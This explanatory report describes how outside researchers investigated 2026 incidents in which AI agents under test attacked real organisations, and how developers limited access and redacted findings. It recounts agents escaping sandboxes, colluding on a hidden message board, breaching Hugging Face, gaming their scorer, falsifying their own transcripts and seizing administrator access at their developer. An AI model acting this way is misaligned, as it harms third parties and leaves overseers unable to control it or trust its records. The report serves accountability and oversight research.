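# How outsiders investigate incidents inside AI developers that restrict access

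## What there is to investigate, and who can see it

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly run their models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser, sometimes for days with nobody watching. An incident occurs when an AI system does something its developer or user did not authorise, and this causes or could cause harm. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed incidents in which agents under test had broken into the systems of organisations that had no part in the test.

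Most of the evidence about such an event is on the developer's computers. Outsiders have to rely on data the company supplies, visits to its offices, interviews with its staff, or traces the agents left elsewhere. In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note that no US federal rule requires developers to report incidents involving internal models. They also think existing state laws are unlikely to compel answers, which leaves the public dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

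### The incidents

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that it uses in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes, which OpenAI meant to seal off from the internet and from one another. They shared one facility, an internal store called Artifactory, from which they could fetch software packages.

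Agents had already begun leaving messages for one another in Artifactory in May, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the volume of agent activity took the service down. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline, applied fixes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

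METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that flaws in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve in the intended way, and that these agents looked for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July one of them started what became the main message board, inside Artifactory. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files, many about how to fool the program that would score their work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The attack itself began on 11 July, and about 700 agents took part. Many of them stopped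 running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model (here called the internal model, and HPIM in METR's text). The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

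Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on 19 July prompted an internal investigation at OpenAI, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

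That announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, was found in August. All four happened in exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude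 Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), also from Anthropic, distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

### What the developer holds

The main record is the transcript, the stored account of one agent's run, which contains its instructions, its reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning is called the chain of thought, and it is the text a model writes before and between its actions. A server log can show that an agent used a stolen credential, and the chain of thought can add what the agent wrote just before. In one transcript that METR quotes, an agent had noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Few kinds of human wrongdoing leave a record like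 that. But models do not always write down everything that drives their actions, as Anthropic acknowledges in the longer assessment of its incidents that it published in September 2026. Transcripts are also very long. Many of those from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts.

Besides the transcripts, there are infrastructure logs of network traffic, logins, security alerts and the contents of shared storage, which the machines produce whether or not the agent mentions anything. The message board survived as a record of this kind. OpenAI copied the relevant part of Artifactory on 20 July and got some 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million belonged to the agents' messages and files. An investigator with both the logs and the transcripts can take a message from the board and look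 in the transcripts for the action that produced it.

Investigators can also experiment on the model itself if they can run its weights, the numbers set by training. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw to test whether it would behave differently. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real changed its behavior little, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR's team could not run such experiments on OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

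Developers also keep the training environments and data, meaning the tasks a model practised on and the rewards it received. These can help explain how a tendency arose. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found training runs in which models had earned rewards after exploiting parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch.

The last two holdings are internal records and staff members' memories. Internal messages, incident tickets and meeting notes can establish who knew what, and when. OpenAI's report discloses that an internal team saw message-board activity in May, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance in early July. Both statements are the company's summary of material it holds. Staff also remember things that nobody wrote down. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine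 OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the datasets it was providing. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents followed orders from strangers on a message board. METR's team had no mandate to follow that up.

### Why developers restrict it

Trade secrets are the concern that comes up most often in METR's account. OpenAI let the team print thirty verbatim snippets of chain of thought and had the rest paraphrased. It also removed some figures on the scale of the runs and some context on how it had trained and used the internal model. The concern has some basis, since a competitor could learn a good deal from raw reasoning text.

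Security is a second reason for restricting access, and a strong one for this kind of incident. The transcripts contain working attacks and stolen credentials. The weights belong to a model that has shown it can break into a well-defended company, and every additional person with access increases the risk of theft or misuse.

Privacy, mainly that of the victims, is another reason to limit access. One of Anthropic's incidents involved access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In July, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident, and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected.

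Companies say less about liability. OpenAI ran its response with outside counsel and retained the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist counsel. Axios noted that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its report, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents. A company in that position has reason to expect that anything it shows a friendly investigator may later reach a hostile one.

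A single refusal can serve several of these purposes at once. A redaction that protects a training method may also hide a mistake, and outsiders who see only the redacted document cannot tell whether it does.

### Grades of access

How much an outsider can learn depends first on how much access they have. Anyone can read what companies and victims publish. With more access, an outsider can also get answers or documents from the developer. For example, METR (2026) used non-public materials to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI systems automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was reviewing an argument about risk, not investigating an incident, but its review shows that documents can be enough to establish that an argument is poorly supported. However, someone who only reads documents cannot easily check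 whether the facts in them are true.

| Grade of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public traces only | Published statements, press reports, anything left on open websites | Covino and colleagues' summary of the Hugging Face incident |
| Documents and questionnaires | Papers and written answers that the developer prepares | METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report |
| Supplied datasets | Original records that the developer selects and hands over | The Mythos 5 transcript that Anthropic released |
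| Escorted work on site | Larger datasets, the developer's computing tools and conversations with staff, on its premises and under its supervision | METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI |
| Employee-like access | Records beyond the incident itself, and staff free to discuss confidential matters, over weeks | The agreement between METR and Anthropic |
| Compelled disclosure | Whatever a legal demand covers, whether or not the developer wishes to share it | The Alabama subpoena that Axios reported |

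Real inquiries mix these grades. METR's team at OpenAI worked on site, but mostly with supplied datasets. It could ask for more data, and often got it, but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself. The written terms of the agreement with Anthropic are broader. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits employees to share confidential information. The July plan had also included sampling access, meaning permission to run the models involved. An outsider who works inside a developer on such terms is often called an embedded evaluator. Even under generous terms, an embedded evaluator may see less than an employee can.

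Compelled disclosure is stronger than the other grades of access in some ways and weaker in others. A subpoena may reach internal messages that no invited researcher would see, but documents alone don't let anyone rerun a model or ask an engineer what a spreadsheet column means.

A victim is hard to place on this scale. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it had no access to OpenAI, but it held private records of its own side of the attack that were more detailed than anything the public could see.

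### Six kinds of claim

An inquiry may claim that an event occurred and that nothing else did. It may also make claims about how large the event was, who or what did it, why it happened, and whether anyone or anything concealed it. Evidence that is ample for one of these claims can be nearly worthless for another.

One sound record may be enough to establish that an event occurred. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did this from the company's own logs, without help from OpenAI. But victims do not always notice. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three organisations, and the two that the company had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Those break-ins might never have come to light if Anthropic had not searched its own transcripts.

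To measure the size of an incident, an investigator needs a unit to count and something close to the full set of records. In one attack, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attacker events, METR counted about 700 participating agents, and OpenAI counted 41 servers. These figures can't be converted into one another. A partial set of records can still give a minimum, which is often the most an outsider can honestly offer.

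Hugging Face could not tell from its own evidence who was responsible. Its staff inferred from the pattern of activity that an autonomous system of agents was at work, and they said so. They did not know which model powered it, and wondered whether it was a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an openly available model that had none. The agents were actually running inside another company's safety test, so neither guess was right. Identifying the company required matching credentials held by OpenAI with credentials held by Hugging Face. Identifying the model, and then the individual agent behind a given step, required OpenAI's transcripts.

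METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. This is a problem for anyone who relies on transcripts as evidence. In the reasoning METR saw, agents aimed the tampering at the automated scorer and rarely wrote about evading human detection. Whether people at a company hid anything is a separate matter. METR's agreed questions covered the agents' conduct but not how OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

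Explaining why an agent acted as it did involves at least its apparent reasons at the time and whatever in its training or circumstances produced them. Even the apparent reasons are hard to establish. Covino and colleagues, working from public information, explained that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to their test. METR's team, which had the transcripts, concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI-run classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour ranked that motive first for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records first for about 30, though METR had no time to check the labels carefully. Chains of thought can also mislead their readers. Anthropic said in July that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation as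 too strong because it had relied on what Claude said it believed, and described the reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

The claim that nothing else happened is the hardest to verify. A single transcript can prove that a break-in took place, but ruling out others takes a complete set of records and a search that would have found another case if there had been one. Anthropic's July review did not cover a complete set. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these included the fourth incident. The company discovered the gap while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and reported no further case of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the first review provided, but it still depends on which transcripts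 the company chose to include and on an AI model's reading of them.

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could not have supported such a claim, because its terms excluded the question of whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. OpenAI's report lists two other intrusions, one into the workspace of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and one into a user's account on an unnamed service.

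## How the developer sets the terms and edits the report

METR and OpenAI agreed the terms of the Hugging Face investigation on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The team began work at OpenAI's offices at half past six that evening. The agreement allowed it to examine seven questions, which METR lists in its report. In shortened form, they were:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, keep them for testing or intend them for release?
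2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change as the attack went on?
5. Did they actively try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did separate instances of the models work together, and how?
7. Did ExploitGym, the benchmark, contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published the day before, in a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked METR to add the seventh. It was a reasonable question, because impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs make the task impossible. But the agreement excluded the agents' training, the other obvious influence on them. METR could therefore write about how the test had contributed to the attack, but could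 not examine how OpenAI's training choices had. As a result, the report may give the benchmark more weight than a full account of the causes would.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on the start date and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the end date. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date. METR could not check the start date, because whether agents had gained such access earlier was out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, so METR had little to say about the days before that.

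These dates suit an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, but they fit less well if the subject is what OpenAI's agents were doing that summer. They leave out the message boards that agents had used since May, and they leave out a later break-in at OpenAI itself. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI said that agents broke further into its own systems after 13 July and had administrator permissions by 19 July on the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory. For anyone worried about a developer losing control of its models, this is arguably as serious as anything the agents did to Hugging Face, but METR's team had no mandate to investigate it.

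The cut-off also limited what METR could publish about evidence it already had. Its copy of the message board ran to 19 July, but it ended every graph at 13 July because later activity was out of scope. Some of its findings therefore apply only up to that date. For example, METR found no agent that had succeeded in editing its own transcript after the fact by 13 July, but the agents gained more control over OpenAI's infrastructure in the following days, and METR could not rule out that one of them succeeded then.

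The scope also kept METR from assessing whether the safeguards OpenAI had switched off would have prevented the attack, though METR thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. METR could not investigate whether the internal model would have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. It also could not assess the full extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

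METR also could not check OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI wrote its own report on the incident, drawing partly on METR's findings, and released it the same day as METR's. By then OpenAI had read several drafts of METR's report, but METR had not seen OpenAI's. Where the two reports agree, both may rest on the same finding rather than on independent evidence.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, METR proposed that developers keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the most serious ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead these investigations, or at least review them in depth.

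The proposal calls for investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The rest concerns where the behaviour came from. Investigators would try to trace it to particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. They would also ask whether it had emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data with AI classifiers. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested training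 a model without parts of the data to see how its behaviour changes.

The agreement with OpenAI covered most of METR's proposed questions about conduct but none about training. METR names three topics from its proposal that the investigation did not cover: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. Access was also narrower than proposed, since the team could not run the internal model.

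Leaving out the broader pattern is a serious omission, because METR already had reason to think one existed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping sandboxes, fabricating results or covering their tracks. Even a detailed inquiry into one attack can leave readers unsure whether it was a rare event or an unusually visible case of something common.

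METR acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. Its agreement with OpenAI was for a narrower investigation of this kind. How much the limited scope matters depends on whether someone with the necessary access later investigates the questions it left out.

### Three visits and six drafts

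The original plan allowed for two days on OpenAI's premises. On the first visit, which ended at 10 p.m. on 31 July, the team spoke to about eight researchers and began writing its report in the building. OpenAI controlled how the draft left the building, and the next morning sent it, with some supporting material, to the team's outside accounts. The team finished the report and submitted it that evening. METR wrote in this first version that it could not draw confident conclusions, because it did not know how complete its data were and had received the full copy of the message board only late on the last day.

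OpenAI sent comments on 2 August, and METR returned a heavily revised draft that night. On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data but described the request as optional. METR was willing to publish sooner with the data it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose this option, saying that the complete data would take substantial additional time to reconstruct and share. It invited the team back on 5 and 6 August to ask how the existing datasets had been created.

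In the draft it submitted on 7 August, METR warned more pointedly that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI replied on 12 August with comments, redactions and its own calculation, which supported the warning. It had also collected a more complete set of transcripts, and it offered METR a third visit to examine them. METR sent a revised draft and a new data request the next day, and OpenAI agreed to most of the request. The METR team returned on 15 and 16 August and submitted a much-changed report on 19 August. OpenAI sent redactions and comments on 20 August, METR sent back a sixth version on 21 August, and OpenAI sent its last redactions and edits on 24 August. Both organisations published on 26 August.

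The team ended up with far more evidence than it would have gathered in the original two days. METR credits this to OpenAI's openness, and OpenAI did choose to let the team return twice during a busy period. METR also had some leverage, because its report would prominently state that the data were incomplete unless OpenAI supplied more. The later visits changed the data but not the seven questions or the dates.

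METR did much of its writing after leaving the building, when it could no longer check the records. It added one episode at that stage, in which an agent came under pressure from another to wreck its own task in an experiment that might help the group. The agent's reasoning suggests that it agreed, but METR could not confirm that it went through with it. Elsewhere, METR says that it had seen many similar passages of reasoning but had failed to collect them before it left.

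### What OpenAI could take out

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but kept the right to redact any other non-public information from the published report. Since most of METR's evidence was non-public, OpenAI could redact almost everything that it or Hugging Face had not already made public.

According to OpenAI, the transcripts METR read were unredacted. The redactions came later, when METR published its findings, and affected the agents' chains of thought most. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred verbatim excerpts. OpenAI allowed METR to print thirty, and METR chose which ones. METR put its paraphrases of others in curly brackets and used angle brackets to mark any part whose meaning it was unsure of.

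This notation tells the reader whether the words are the agent's or METR's, but it does not let the reader check METR's interpretation. The agents wrote in a clipped private shorthand that even the investigators sometimes failed to understand, and a paraphrase in fluent English can make a muddled thought look settled. One agent, for example, had developed a way to falsify the commands in its transcript, and then seemed to express doubt about whether it could use the trick to fake a legitimate success. That passage was not among METR's thirty, and METR was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so the public has only METR's impression of the agent's doubts.

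OpenAI also removed numbers. Where an agent considered its remaining budget, the report has a bracketed phrase such as "very large budget left" instead of the figure. OpenAI also cut details about resets, in which an agent's working environment returned to an earlier state and recent entries vanished from its transcript. METR published a graph of when resets happened, but OpenAI redacted the counts and the method behind them. METR added that it might have rounded the counts in a way it chose not to describe.

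One of these cuts affects the evidence for a finding. METR first calculated that the agents had lost 7.5% of their running time to resets after they found the message board. It then judged that this figure overstated the loss of actual activity and lowered its estimate to 3–4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the adjustment, so readers cannot check it, although METR reports that a separate method, tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them, gave a consistent result.

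Besides redactions, OpenAI's comments led METR to make corrections and to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many such comments are useful, because a company's engineers will notice mistakes about their own systems that a visitor cannot. But a change of emphasis can alter what readers remember, and unlike a redaction, it isn't marked with brackets in the text. METR disclosed that it had made these changes but did not identify each one.

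### What the redaction summary statement means

METR put what it calls a redaction summary statement at the top of its report. In it, METR writes that, apart from cuts the report explicitly notes, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions."

The statement is METR's judgement. When OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would let readers know what kind of material was missing. The statement covers the cuts they could not agree on how to describe. Readers may infer that METR, which knew what the uncut text said, did not believe any of these cuts was important to its answers. Outsiders could not work this out from the published text.

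Readers cannot assume that every cut is noted, since OpenAI may have removed other things that METR considered unimportant. The statement also gives no assurance about the cuts METR did note, because it excludes them. METR separately said it thought the missing details about resets were immaterial, but it did not say the same of the missing context on how OpenAI had trained and used the internal model.

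The statement is also limited to METR's conclusions, which covered seven questions about eighteen days. If a draft had mentioned in passing which managers at OpenAI knew of the alert on 27 June, OpenAI could have removed that detail and the statement would still have been true, because none of the conclusions depended on it. The statement also doesn't cover records that METR never saw, or the edits to tone and emphasis.

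A reassurance like this is informative only if the people giving it would sometimes withhold it. METR had used almost the same wording about all four companies in its earlier study of internal agents, so a sceptic could have taken it for boilerplate, but in November 2026 METR published something quite different about Anthropic.

### Other agreements

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It did not concern the company's incidents, but its terms make a useful comparison. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority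 of the evidence METR found most informative. It also provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal for such important questions.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have disclosed commercially sensitive information and risked giving competitors a roadmap, which would have worsened the dangers METR worried about. This is a good argument for keeping research methods private, but it applies only partly to an incident. It might justify withholding how OpenAI trained the internal model, but hardly who responded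 to an alert or how many outside systems the agents entered.

A company that heavily redacts its report does not necessarily control the reviewer's verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, so readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to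 two.

A report can also contain no redactions and still rest on evidence that the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, has no specific redactions requested by the company. Yet METR drew on a draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to its questions, and passages missing from the public version of the risk report. It tried to indicate wherever this evidence informed its conclusions.

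OpenAI's pilot of embedded evaluation had the tightest publication terms. It ran from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the team's first two visits for the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary cannot judge how much is missing.

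The same company and two outside organisations thus worked under two sets of publication rules in the same weeks. There was no technical reason for the pilot's rules to be stricter about acknowledging redactions, since admitting that text was cut reveals no secrets. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

By the autumn both developers were promising outsiders something closer to an employee's access. Anthropic's September agreement with METR covered Anthropic's own hacking incidents. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI announced four independent assessors: METR and the research labs Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The magazine Mother Jones found that the assessors' terms fell short of Altman's commitment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment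 would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written then that evaluators' access to code, including training code, and infrastructure should ideally be comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of part of Anthropic's February risk report | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The published review rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see | METR |
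| Pilot at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Escort, company devices, a summary for the public, no independent disclosure of redactions | The Straits Times |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Supplied transcripts and messages, conversations with researchers | Seven questions, eighteen days of events, thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning | METR |
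| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August–October | Internal data on model performance and training, interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had | METR |
| Agreement on Anthropic's incidents, September | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, staff free to share confidential information | An initial term of eight weeks | Anthropic |
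| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Four months of work inside the company | OpenAI chooses which staff it meets, and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Mother Jones |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Models, safety documentation and researchers | OpenAI approves each of these in advance | Mother Jones |

The remaining two assessors are hard to place in the table. OpenAI described METR's terms only as "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, announced that it would have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems and would use its tools to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Because Goodfire would help improve the models as well as assess them, its role is harder to compare with an investigator's.

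### Money, goodwill and independence

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, in line with its standing policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with Anthropic, which paid METR nothing but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

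The credits seem to be better evidence of how much the work depended on OpenAI's cooperation than of a reward, since METR spent them on reading OpenAI's transcripts. The filters that stop OpenAI's public models from helping with hacking initially interfered with the analysis, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI gave the team a version without the filters, which METR called crucial, and raised the limit on how quickly the team could process text. A less helpful company could have crippled the inquiry by leaving its ordinary restrictions in place, even if it granted every request for records.

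METR also needs companies to invite it back. In a footnote to the August report, it said that its work relies on strong working relationships with them. During the investigation, it was aware that it might give developers a reason not to bring in outsiders after future incidents. It said this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and its conclusions on the questions in scope.

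The admission gives no examples, so a reader cannot tell whether METR softened an adjective or left out a paragraph. Some evidence counts against the worst interpretation. The report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly taking part in an attack and discusses the weaknesses of its own data at length. METR was also blunt about Anthropic's redactions in November, although it depends on Anthropic for access too. But in these cases METR had firm facts to report. Pressure to stay on good terms is more likely to show in tone, and in how hard an investigator bargains over scope before the work begins. The August scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the subject on which a frank report would have been most awkward for the company.

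Mother Jones argues that arrangements like these are not truly independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. The magazine was also unimpressed by the August inquiry, which involved six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence. It discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The lawsuit may have sharpened the article's tone, but its account of the terms comes largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

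METR argues that giving outsiders early access inside the company, even on imperfect terms, is much better than giving them none. It called the August exercise an excellent precedent and praised the OpenAI staff who had answered its questions and collected data for it. OpenAI said the pilot's findings had strengthened its safeguards and would help shape future work with outside evaluators. The August report partly supports METR's case. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned from public traces that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and METR published that finding in detail even though OpenAI had the right to redact.

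The critics have a stronger case about who chooses what an assessor sees. In August METR could at least ask to speak to the researchers investigating the incident, but OpenAI will select the staff whom Apollo meets. An assessor can note that a company withheld a document, but it may not know about an engineer who would have given a different account. The differences between the agreements will also make the results hard to compare. If Apollo and Transluce both report that they found nothing alarming, Apollo's finding will be based on four months inside the company, and Transluce's on the models, documents and people that OpenAI approved in advance.

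## Finding out how much of the record was handed over

Completeness is the share of the relevant records that the investigators received. To estimate it, they need information from outside those records, because a folder of 285 transcripts looks the same whether the company holds 300 relevant ones or 3,000.

A complete record matters most for claims that something did not happen. METR found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human to what was going on, and none that did. The second finding could be wrong if the record left out even one agent.

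### The transcripts OpenAI supplied

When METR's team started work on 29 July, OpenAI gave it about 80 transcripts and a reconstruction of the message board with about 150,000 entries. The team asked for more, and by the end of the first visit it had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the agents' 1.2 million entries on the board, of which the reconstruction had contained about an eighth.

The team learned only on its second visit how OpenAI had chosen the 285. OpenAI told METR that it had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", including mentions of Hugging Face's domain and internal systems, the vulnerabilities the agents had used, a hijacked server they had used as a staging ground, and the location of the message board inside Artifactory. METR left a few other keywords out of its report because they name companies that nobody had publicly connected to the incident.

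On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had chosen by a much simpler rule, similar to one METR had proposed. It took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the text "github-remote-cache/zz". The storage area that held the message board was called "github-remote-cache". Agents began their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put messages at the top. The internal model produced 1,074 of the transcripts and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122.

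The new set overlapped with the old one, and together they came to about 1,300 transcripts. By subtraction, about 180 of the original 285 were probably also in the new set. If so, OpenAI's earlier selection included only about 15% of the agents that the simple rule found.

### Why a simple rule is better evidence

OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts for signs of intrusion, so anyone who used them to estimate what share of the agents on the board had joined the attack would have got too high a figure. Under the later rule, an agent qualified if its transcript contained the board's address, whatever it went on to do. Because the data then included agents that had not joined the attack, METR could say that about 700 of roughly 1,200 took part.

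Readers can also work out what a published rule would miss. This one would miss an agent that heard about the attack through another channel. OpenAI applied the rule to two models, so it would also miss an agent that ran on a third. It would also miss a transcript that had lost the only passage in which the board appeared.

This is much harder to do for the earlier selection, even with a list of its keywords. The board's location was one of them, so a search for every transcript that mentioned it should have returned more than a thousand. OpenAI supplied 285, presumably because it required several indicators at once or picked from among the results. The explanation METR quotes does not make clear which.

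But OpenAI ran the simple rule too. METR could not query OpenAI's storage, so it could not directly confirm that the search had covered every transcript or that OpenAI had handed over every match. It needed a way to check the result without relying on OpenAI's description of the search.

### Tracing messages to their authors

METR could use the message board to check how much of the record it had received. An agent, or a program that an agent had set up, wrote each message, and that agent's transcript, if intact, would contain the command that posted it. The team could draw messages at random and search its transcripts for the agents behind them. The share of messages it could match to an agent is an estimate of how much of the board's traffic came from agents in the dataset.

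The team sampled only ordinary messages, excluding files. To share a file, an agent had to split it into hundreds or thousands of fragments and post each one separately, and these fragments made up about 87% of the 1.2 million entries. A random sample of all entries would mostly have tested whether METR had the transcripts of the few agents that shared the largest files.

METR first ran the test on its second visit, when it had 285 transcripts. It sampled 100 messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the agents that had written and read each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found which agents had written three of those. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and found which agents had written six.

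No new transcripts had arrived in between. The first search had missed three authors whose transcripts were already in the dataset. Misses like this make a dataset look less complete than it is. METR may also have made the dataset look more complete than it was by leaving relevant messages out of the count. It relied on the transcripts of a message's writer and readers to judge whether the message concerned the attack, so a relevant message would have been harder to recognise if all those transcripts were missing.

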